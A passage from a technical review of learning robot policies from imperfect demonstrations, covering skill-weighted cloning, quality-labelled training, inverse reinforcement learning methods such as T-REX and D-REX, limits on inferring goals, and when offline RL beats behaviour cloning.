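Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the policy, so the second method doesn't use predicted scores. It reconstructs the flawed part of the data by weighting each scored pair by 1 − r, then mixes this with the policy's behaviour. It trains the policy until the mixture resembles the whole dataset. Since both contain the same flawed behaviour, the policy's contribution must then match the optimal behaviour. This method learned more slowly than the first but eventually performed better, and came close to optimal performance in four simulated movement tasks. Both methods far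 outperformed adversarial imitation that treated all the data as equally good.

Confidence scores may be easier to collect than good demonstrations, because people can often judge a performance they couldn't give themselves. Wu and colleagues use the example of basketball fans, but the scores in their experiments came from a classifier trained on the demonstrations, not from people. Adding random noise to these scores did little harm in the one task where they tried it. However, human judges may make consistent errors, such as mistaking speed for skill, which random noise doesn't test for.

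### Estimating skill without quality labels

Beliaev and colleagues need no scores, only a record of who gave each demonstration. Their method assumes that everyone is trying to follow the same good policy and sometimes acts at random instead. If person i has skill ρ in situation s, a number between 0 and 1, the method models that person's actions as

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

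Here π_θ is the shared policy the method learns, and |𝒜| is the number of possible actions. A person with a skill of 1 follows the shared policy exactly, and a person with a skill of 0 picks each action with equal probability. When actions are continuous, a less skilled person's movements vary more widely around those of the shared policy.

The method calculates a person's skill in the current situation from two lists of numbers. One list gives how much each of several abilities matters in that situation, and the other gives how good the person is at each. The method multiplies the matching entries, adds the results and squeezes the total to between 0 and 1. It learns both lists and the shared policy together by maximising the probability of the recorded actions.

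Differentiating the log of that probability shows that this, too, is a form of weighted cloning. Each recorded action influences the shared policy with the weight

$$w=\frac{\rho_i(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\rho_i(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+(1-\rho_i(s))/|\mathcal{A}|}$$

which is the probability that the person was following the policy at that moment rather than acting at random. Suppose there are ten possible actions and the shared policy currently gives one of them a probability of 1%. If someone with a skill of 0.9 takes that action, its weight is 0.47, so the policy takes the surprise seriously. If someone with a skill of 0.1 takes it, its weight is 0.01 and the policy largely ignores it.

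The method did better than its competitors in 21 of 23 settings. In a simulated obstacle course with ten demonstrators, only one of them competent, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.18 for cloning. Bad demonstrators can't explain all of that difference, since cloning scored only 0.63 when all ten were competent. On the human recordings of the nut task, the method had an average success rate of 66.4% over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. When the data came from all six operators, the two methods tied at 78.0%.

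All of these results come from giving each person a single skill level for the whole task. Letting skill vary by situation made no difference until the last experiment, which Beliaev and colleagues designed to require it. The learner had to unlock a door, get past a strip of lava and reach a target. Each of three simulated demonstrators was perfect at one of these tasks, and at the other two acted well only part of the time:

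| Good actions outside their speciality | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The numbers are average rewards, with a maximum of about 1. When each demonstrator was good at only one thing, the learned policy beat the best of them, because a policy that copies several specialists can combine their skills. When all the demonstrators were good, the policy did slightly worse than they did.

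The method also estimated the skill of chess players from their endgames. It ranked five groups of players correctly, with estimates ranging only from 0.921 to 0.933. Beliaev and colleagues had already grouped the players by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator, which made the test easier.

The main weakness is the assumption that mistakes are random. If every operator reaches short of the collar, the model will learn to do the same and will rate the operators who do this most consistently as the most skilled.

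### When nearly every action is wrong

*Imitating the Imperfect* allows for mistakes that follow a pattern. Its method assumes that each demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same flawed behaviour, in different proportions. It first trains a network to guess who produced each pair of situation and action. Let α_i be the share of person i's pairs that are good, and f the probability that a particular pair is good if good and flawed pairs were equally common. When everyone contributes the same amount of data,

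$$P(\text{person } i\mid s,a)\;\propto\;\alpha_i f+(1-\alpha_i)(1-f)$$

Suppose two demonstrators contribute the same number of actions, and one acts well 15% of the time and the other 5%. A good action then has a 75% chance of coming from the first demonstrator, while a flawed action has a 47% chance. Knowing who tends to take an action is therefore some evidence of its quality, even though both demonstrators are usually wrong.

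The values of α_i are unknown, so the method starts with random guesses. It uses them to score every pair, then sets each α_i to the fraction of that person's pairs that scored above one half, and repeats both steps. If everyone's estimated skill is almost the same at the end, it starts again from new guesses.

The data don't show which of the two behaviours is good, because swapping the labels would fit the data equally well. Someone who knows the task has to check a few pairs to decide. The researchers used five checks and found that a single check worked about as well.

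The policy then practises the task with the scores as its reward, while further training corrects the scores. In the hardest test, six simulated demonstrators acted well between 5% and 15% of the time. Before practice, only 43% to 79% of the pairs that the method labelled good were actually good, depending on the task. Afterwards, at least 88% were. The table compares the method's returns with those of other methods. The last column shows adversarial imitation trained only on the good pairs, which requires knowing in advance which pairs are good.

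| Simulated robot | Cloning | Beliaev and colleagues' method | *Imitating the Imperfect* | Good pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

Behaviour cloning and the method from Beliaev and colleagues learn only from recordings, so the comparison favours a method that can also practise. But practice explains only part of the difference, because adversarial imitation, which also practised, reached only 1,440 on the ant task when it used all the data without any scores.

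The test was favourable to the method in other ways. All six demonstrators shared the same flawed behaviour, whereas real people have different bad habits. During practice, the method also keeps a fixed share of the data as its good examples, and the researchers set this share to the true average, about 10%, which someone with unlabelled recordings wouldn't know.

### Telling the policy how good each recording is

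Another approach is to train on everything but give the policy a description of each recording's quality as an extra input. When the robot is working, the operator asks for high quality. Ai and colleagues did this with π0.7, a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion parameters. Such a model is a robot policy built on a network trained on images and text, and it turns camera images and instructions into movements. They gave it three kinds of label:

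- **Speed** is the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps (ten seconds on most of their robots).
- **Quality** is a score from 1 to 5 that a person gives to the whole recording.
- **Mistake** records whether the robot made an error in the current segment, such as missing a grasp. People mark these segments too.

The training objective is still cloning, with the label m added to what the policy sees. A policy that learned the data perfectly would then follow Bayes' rule:

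$$\pi(a\mid s,m)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,P(m\mid s,a)$$

Suppose operators grip the sleeve 70% of the time and pause 30%. Half of the grips come from recordings with the top quality score, but only a tenth of the pauses do. When the policy is given the top score as input, it grips with a probability of 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.03), or 92%. The poor recordings don't make it more likely to pause, and they still help it learn what shirts look like and how cloth moves.

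During training, Ai and colleagues hid all the labels in 15% of cases and sometimes hid individual labels, so that the policy could also work without them. At run time, they always asked for a quality of 5 and no mistakes. They set the speed so that only 15% of the recordings of that task were faster. If they had asked for the fastest recorded time, the policy would have had few examples to learn from.

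They could also exaggerate the effect of the labels. The policy calculates the movement it would make with the labels and without them, then amplifies the difference.

The most direct test used recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts with robot arms. Ai and colleagues ranked the recordings by speed and fold quality and made four datasets: the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. They trained two models on each dataset, one with the labels and one without. With labels, performance kept improving as recordings were added, even though their average quality fell. Without labels, adding the poorer recordings could make the policy worse.

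So for the same recordings, whether more data helped depended on whether the policy had information about which ones were good. The experiment covers one kind of task and one model per condition. It also changes the amount and quality of the data together, so it doesn't show how much the policy trained on the best 30% would have improved with more demonstrations of the same quality.

Labels mattered in other tasks too. Ai and colleagues trained a version of π0.7 without labels and tested it on making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It did worse on every task, with the largest drop in successes per hour. Performance also fell when they left out recordings of earlier robot policies' attempts. Some of those policies had already improved through reinforcement learning, so π0.7 was not learning from human skill alone.

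This method needs more labels than the others. Speed can be labelled automatically, but people have to watch the recordings to score their quality and find the mistakes, unless a reward or another model can do it. The method also assumes that the data contains some good examples of each part of the task, because without them the policy has nothing to copy when top quality is requested.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

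A robot can ask for the demonstrations it needs, instead of having recordings sorted afterwards. DAgger and its successors call on the demonstrator when the policy gets into trouble. In *DISEIL* (2026), Khanal, A V and Rana point out that, by default, the demonstrator then corrects whichever failure came up, starting from wherever the robot had got to. If one kind of failure is common, the robot may use all its requests on it. The original mistake may also have happened well before help arrives, so the demonstration shows how to recover from it but not how to avoid it.

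Their system lets the policy practise and then works through these steps:

1. For each failed attempt, find the first moment when the policy's error measure rises above a threshold and stays there.
2. Describe that moment in a few numbers: the object's position and angle, the gripper's distance from it, and how far into the attempt it came.
3. Group similar failures together.
4. Choose one of the largest groups, favouring severe failures and kinds that earlier demonstrations have not already addressed.
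5. Have a language model propose a starting position for the next demonstration. Reject it if the robot couldn't reach it or the policy can already succeed from there.

After each new demonstration, the policy trains again from scratch. Khanal and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, each with two types of input. In one of these ten settings, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into place. A policy cloned from 20 demonstrations succeeded 46% of the time. After 20 more that the system requested, it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 82% to 94% for versions of DAgger that chose differently.

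The system had the highest average in all ten settings, with one tie. Its lead over the best alternative averaged 2.8 percentage points. In the three settings where the researchers varied the budget, the lead was 9.1 points after 10 requested demonstrations, but only 2.9 after 20 and 2.8 after 40. With enough demonstrations, even carelessly chosen ones cover most of the failures. Every method asked for help where the policy was struggling, so the results don't show how much an equal number of ordinary demonstrations would have helped.

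Most of the benefit seems to come from grouping the failures. Picking the failure with the highest error instead lowered success by 4.4 points on average, though the researchers tested this in only three settings. Without grouping, the individual demonstrations were just as unfamiliar to the policy, but more of them addressed the same weakness.

The labels in this method come from the simulator, which supplies the exact position of every object. A real robot would have to estimate those positions from its cameras. The demonstrators were also mostly programs, which don't get tired or make careless mistakes. The budget is measured in demonstrations, not the time they take. Because the system requests each demonstration from an earlier point in the attempt, a person might have to control the robot for longer each time, which would offset some of the saving.

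## Can the intended goal be inferred from flawed demonstrations?

Sorting and labelling recordings helps a policy imitate the good parts, but someone must have performed those parts. If a learner could work out what people were trying to achieve, it could look for ways of achieving it that nobody demonstrated. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to do this by searching for a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour, then training a policy to maximise it. For example, if no operator folds a shirt in under 50 seconds, but the recordings suggest they are all trying to be quick, a robot might learn to do it in 30.

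Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally and described every reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. One of them is a reward of zero everywhere, because all behaviour is then equally good.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed how to learn a policy without determining the correct reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and whether it is touching another car. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature totals match the demonstrator's. That policy earns nearly the same return as the demonstrator whatever the weights are, so if the demonstrator performs badly, the policy performs badly too.

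### Treating mistakes as noise

To allow for mistakes, many later methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often and make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the usual version, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the return a person can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action.

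Suppose a person can either grip a sleeve or pause, pausing makes the fold two seconds slower, and β is 0.5 per second. They grip with probability e¹/(e¹ + 1), or 73%. If pausing made the fold ten seconds slower, they would grip 99% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse calculation, inferring the difference in value from how often people choose each action. If people grip 70% of the time, gripping is better by ln(0.7/0.3)/0.5, or about 1.7 seconds. A policy that optimises this reward always grips.

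In a single situation, inferring a reward is no better than choosing the most common action, but the reward can also apply in other situations. If many such choices suggest that people want to save time, a robot can try to save time in situations where every demonstrator was slow.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the exponential rule to whole routes instead of single actions. If three equally good roads lead to a town and two of them share their first stretch, applying the rule at each junction gives the separate road a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. Applying it to whole routes gives each road a probability of one third, which fits better with the idea that equally good plans are equally likely.

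The researchers inferred the preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of driving. Given the start and end of a new trip, the route their model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The test measured how well the model predicted drivers' routes, so it doesn't show whether the model could find better ones.

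Assuming that people are noisily rational can lead us to infer a goal from a consistent mistake. If a delay in the remote control makes people pause 70% of the time when they should grip, the same calculation implies that pausing is worth 1.7 seconds. A policy that optimised this inferred reward would pause every time, whereas a clone would pause 70% of the time.

### When the learner knows what counts as good

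A little prior knowledge can prevent this. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire assume that someone has listed the features that matter and whether each is good or bad. In driving, for example, the learner knows that speed is good and collisions are bad, but not how to weigh one against the other.

Let μ_i(π) be the total amount of feature i that a policy π collects over an attempt, with later steps counting for less, and let w_i be its unknown weight. The features all point in the good direction, so the weights are positive or zero, and they add up to one. The learner looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the demonstrator's policy, π_D:

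$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\,\sum_i w_i\big[\mu_i(\pi)-\mu_i(\pi_D)\big]$$

This is a game in which an opponent picks the weights that minimise the learner's improvement. If a policy improves the speed total by 0.2 and the collision total by 0.1, the opponent puts all the weight on collisions, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.1.

The learner's guaranteed margin over the demonstrator is never negative. If the learner knew the weights, it could use the best policy for them, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that the learner can guarantee just as much when it must choose before the weights are set, provided it can pick at random from several policies. The algorithm finds such a mixture of policies in rounds. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy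 compares worst with the demonstrator.

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a simple driving game, with one demonstrator who drove fast and ignored collisions and another who drove slowly and tried to hit things:

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Policy learned from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
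| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Policy learned from the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Policy learned without a demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Abbeel and Ng's earlier method reproduced both demonstrators' speeds and collision rates exactly. The policy learned from the bad demonstrator performed the same as one learned without demonstrations, so its skill came from the list of features, not the demonstrations.

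If it is uncertain whether more of a feature is better or worse, the learner can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature reduces the guaranteed improvement over the demonstrator to zero, and the method goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

### T-REX: learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

For many tasks, nobody can list the right features, but people can still tell which of two attempts was better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used such judgements in a method called T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). Unlike the quality scores in the previous section, which help a policy choose what to copy, the rankings here train a separate reward:

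1. Rank the recordings from worst to best.
2. Cut a short clip from each of two recordings, and label the clip from the higher-ranked one as better.
3. Train a neural network to give each moment a reward, so that the better clip has the higher total. Repeat with thousands of pairs.
4. Train a policy by reinforcement learning to maximise the network's reward.

For clips A and B, the network's rewards r imply a probability that B is better:

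$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{\sum_{s\in B}r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in A}r(s)}+e^{\sum_{s\in B}r(s)}}$$

Training raises the probability of the given labels. This applies noisy rationality to comparisons, and developers train reward models for chatbots in much the same way. If clip A has a total reward of 1 and clip B has 3, the formula gives B an 88% chance of being better. Some labels are wrong because a good recording can contain a bad clip, but using many clips lets the network learn from only a few recordings.

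T-REX can surpass the best demonstration because its learned reward can score unseen behaviour even higher. If people rank 60-second folds above 90-second folds and 90-second folds above 120-second folds, a reward that subtracts a point per second fits their ranking and also scores a 30-second fold above all of them, though nobody performed one. But a reward for jerky movement would also fit the ranking if the faster operators happened to be jerkier. A ranking also provides no information about a mistake that every recording contains to the same degree.

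For most of their tests, Brown and colleagues used recordings of partly trained game-playing programs and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. T-REX beat the best of 12 demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games, and in four it more than doubled that demonstration's score.

The exceptions show how extrapolation fails. In *Hero*, the policy scored zero. In *Pong*, the network learned to give higher rewards to long games that neither side wins by much, although the policy still improved slightly on the demonstrations. In *Q\*bert*, the network's rewards matched the true scores poorly, yet the policy scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. T-REX also clearly improved on the demonstrations for two simulated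 robots, but with one set of demonstrations for a third, four-legged robot, it did worse than the demonstrator.

Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human recording in three games (*Q\*bert*, *Space Invaders* and *Video Pinball*) but not in *Ms. Pac-Man* or *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Human rankings are less accurate than true scores. Six paid online workers compared each pair of videos of the programs' games, and their most common answer was right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test with a simulated one-legged robot, it performed well until about 15% of the comparisons were wrong.

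### D-REX: making the ranking with noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for anyone to rank the recordings. Their method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), first clones the demonstrator. It then runs the clone on the task, replacing some of its actions with random ones. In the Atari tests, the share of random actions was 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with 20 attempts at each level. D-REX assumes that attempts with a smaller share of random actions are better, and passes this ranking to T-REX.

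The noise helps show which features matter. If collisions become more common as the noise increases, the network learns to penalise them. If the background colour stays the same at every noise level, the network gives it no weight.

The two methods started from different demonstrations, so the table gives the best demonstration for each. Each policy's score is an average from the best of three training runs, so it somewhat overstates how well a typical run of either method performs.

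| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| *Breakout* | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| *Enduro* | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| *Hero* | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| *Pong* | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| *Q\*bert* | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| *Seaquest* | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| *Space Invaders* | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

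D-REX also beat the best demonstration with both simulated robots, bringing its total to eight of nine tasks. The *Q\*bert* score is not a fair measure of skill, because the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The network may also have learned only to reward staying alive, since noisy players die sooner. To check this, the researchers trained other policies with a reward of one point for every moment survived, and D-REX did better than these policies in every game except *Pong*.

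They also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the demonstrations. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features and is never wrong by more than ε_r in any situation, it is enough that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_D)>\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{2\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible return, and ε_opt measures how far the learner's feature totals are from those of the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to one point per step, a return cannot exceed 100. If the learned reward is wrong by up to 0.1 per step, improvement is guaranteed only if the demonstrations are more than 20 points short. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, provided the learner can still infer the reward.

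D-REX may learn to reward a habit that all the demonstrators share. If every operator pauses before gripping, the clone does too. The random actions that D-REX adds to the clone's behaviour interrupt these pauses, so pausing is most common in the attempts it ranks highest, and the network may learn to reward it. D-REX therefore suits clumsy demonstrators better than consistently mistaken ones.

*Imitating the Imperfect* raises two further objections. In complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases, which would make the ranking wrong. Also, T-REX and D-REX both finish learning the reward before the policy starts training. The policy can then reach situations unlike any in the recordings, where the reward network's estimates are unreliable. These objections are arguments rather than test results, although the *Hero* and *Pong* failures are consistent with the second.

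### Separating goals from mistakes

All of these methods rely on an assumption about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and error). An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and many pairs produce the same behaviour. For someone who folds shirts quickly but sometimes hesitates, they include:

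| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To fold quickly | Well, with some hesitation |
| Nothing | Makes these movements whatever the goal |
| To make exactly these movements | Perfectly |
| To fold slowly | Always does the opposite of what would help |

Any reward fits the behaviour if the planner is strange enough. More data does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer can already predict every action perfectly. The robot could also perform badly, because whatever policy it follows, there is some reward for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

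When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann treated each explanation as a pair, a goal and a way of planning, and measured its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Those in which the person wants nothing, or wants only to make exactly these movements, contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest. The explanation in which the person wants the opposite and plans as if their goal were reversed is about as simple as the true one, because it only adds two minus signs. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

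They also argue, without proof, that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include facts like these.

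People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A learner needs some of these assumptions too. For example, assuming that demonstrators are usually fairly good at getting what they want rules out the possibility that they always act against their own goals.

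A learner can also use human rankings of the attempts to infer the goal. An operator who fumbles every fold may still recognise the best one, so a ranking contains information that the folding does not. But ranking is also a kind of behaviour, and the learner has to assume that people usually rank the better attempt higher.

### Learning how people err

A learner can study people's mistakes directly if it already knows the goals they are pursuing. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated people who moved around small grids containing rewards and penalties. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others overestimated or underestimated the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 simulated people also acted with some randomness.

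A neural network learned to predict how each person moved in 7,000 grids where the rewards were known. The researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other grids, by searching for those that best explained the person's movements. They measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards:

| Assumption about the person | Share of the maximum reward |
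|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Close to optimal at first, then adjusted to fit the behaviour | 86.4% |
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |

The third method used no known goals. When the researchers removed its starting assumption that people are close to optimal, its result fell to 2.6%, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Learning the biases required a network that only approximated planning, which reduced the reward recovered. For a person who acted optimally, the method with known goals recovered 86.9% of the reward, while an exact planner recovered 98.1%. The exact planner was also better for all five people with a consistent bias and no randomness, although it did not model their biases. To explain a similar result with the optimality assumption, Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer can tell which square is best as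 long as the person eventually reaches it. But the exact planner handled randomness badly, recovering only 8.7% of the reward for two of the random demonstrators.

The experiment relies on a person having the same biases in every task, which is less plausible when the tasks differ more than these grids do. Shah and colleagues had thousands of examples with known goals and did not test real people.

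More recent work uses cloning for the same purpose. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who walks either to work or to a grocery store, and always goes to the store through a park. If the person sets off in another direction that is equally short for both destinations, an observer who knows this habit can conclude that they are probably going to work, but one who assumes only that people take the shortest route can't tell.

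*GRAIL* trains a separate imitation policy for each possible goal and picks the goal whose policy best predicts the new behaviour. In grid tests with consistent biases like this one, it identified the goal almost perfectly, while a method that assumed optimal behaviour scored 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, *GRAIL* can only choose among goals that it already has demonstrations of people pursuing, and these tests included at most six.

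A known bias can even make a goal easier to infer than perfect behaviour would. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference.

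### How much a wrong model matters

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much small inaccuracies in the model distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that, for any set of recordings with continuous actions, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is artificial because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings and not at nearly identical ones, and real people are unlikely to behave this way.

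The optimistic result excludes such people. If θ* contains the numbers that define the true reward and θ̃ those that the learner infers, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big]$$

The right side measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour in the situations the person meets. Halving that difference halves the limit on the squared error in the reward, so more accurate models of people lead to better inferences about the reward.

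The constant c comes from a condition on how behaviour responds to rewards. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. The condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks, but it held for many of the biases that Hong and colleagues simulated. In those tests, and in recordings of real people playing a moon-landing game, small errors in the model of human behaviour did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

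Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, at Oxford, are less optimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard models, including optimality and noisy rationality, before the inferred reward becomes wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they identified the conditions that keep the error below a chosen limit and concluded that even a very slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors. This is compatible with the result of Hong and colleagues, whose guarantee needs the extra condition and also assumes that only one reward fits the data.

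Their guarantee also limits only the error in the reward, not the harm from acting on it. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards, so a robot that optimises a nearly correct reward can still perform badly in an untested environment.

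## When does reinforcement learning on the same recordings beat copying them?

For many tasks, such as folding a shirt, it is easy to check whether an attempt succeeded, so the reward doesn't have to be inferred. Once someone has marked each recording as a success or a failure, offline RL can train a policy on those recordings without any new attempts. Cloning can use the same recordings and is much simpler, so offline RL is worth using only if the rewards lead to a better policy.

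### Joining pieces of different attempts

Most offline RL methods estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from an action if the policy acts well afterwards. Each recorded step contains a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. The method goes through these steps many times and updates its estimates with the rule

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards.

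Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, illustrate the benefit with a maze. In a simplified version, two corridors cross at E:

```
        C
        |
A ----- E ----- B
        |
        D  (goal)
```

One person walked from A through E to B and earned nothing. Another walked from C through E to D and earned a reward of 1. Nobody walked from A to D. Suppose γ is 0.9 and all values start at zero. The first pass through the recordings gives the step from E to D a value of 1 and leaves the step from E to B at 0. On the next pass, the step from A to E gets a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the best action at E is now the one that leads to D. A policy that always takes the action with the highest value then goes from A through E to D. Researchers call this "stitching".

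Cloning cannot reliably find this route. A clone that sees only its current location turns towards D half the time, because half of the people at E did. If nine people had walked to B and one to D, it would turn towards D one time in ten, or almost never if sampled at a low temperature. A clone that remembers coming from A would go to B, like the person it copied. Keeping only the successful recording would leave no example of what to do at A. Conditioning a policy on a high return, much as π0.7's operators ask for high quality, also fails because no recording that starts at A has a high return.

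A compromise is to estimate how well each action turns out if the demonstrators' usual behaviour follows it, then use those estimates to improve the policy once. In the maze with nine people walking to B and one to D, going from A to E is worth only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 by this estimate. If another recording shows a side door at A that leads to a reward of 0.3, the improved policy takes the door, even though the route to D is worth 0.9.

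### Why offline RL has to be cautious

The update rule uses the value of the best next action, which may be one that nobody tried in that situation. The network can only estimate the value of such an action. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0.2, and the estimates are wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The highest estimate will be about 0.6 on average, and the rule passes this overestimate back to earlier situations. A robot that could practise would try the action and correct the estimate, but a robot limited to a fixed set of recordings cannot.

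Offline RL methods limit their use of untried actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions that the recordings don't support. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values only from recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out well. Other methods prevent the policy from taking actions that are rare in the data.

### What imperfect recordings cost each method

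Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches mathematically. Their comparison depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour. Let d*(s, a) be the share of its steps in which the best policy meets situation s and takes action a, and let μ(s, a) be the share of recorded steps with the same situation and action. The coverage coefficient C* is the smallest number for which

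$$d^*(s,a)\le C^*\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

If gripping the sleeve makes up 2% of the best policy's steps but 1% of the recorded ones, C* is at least 2. It equals 1 only if the recordings match the best policy exactly, and it is infinite if the best policy does something that never appears in the recordings.

Suppose the return is always between 0 and 1, as when each attempt simply succeeds or fails. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall from the best policy is then at most

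$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H\iota}{N}$$

$$\text{offline RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H\iota}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H\iota}{N}$$

Here H is the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ), |S| is the number of possible situations, N is the number of recorded steps and ι is a factor that grows slowly. The offline RL bound is for a cautious method that subtracts a penalty from each action's reward, with smaller penalties for actions that appear more often in the recordings.

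The first term of the cloning bound is a limit on the demonstrator's own shortfall, which more recordings don't reduce. If C* is 1.005 and H is 100, it comes to 0.25, a quarter of the largest possible return. A C* of 1.005 means that the demonstrator chooses wrongly no more than about once in a few hundred steps, but in a long task a single wrong choice can ruin the attempt. Every term in the offline RL bound shrinks as N grows. With |S|ι set to 100, the bounds are:

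| Recorded steps | Cloning | Offline RL |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
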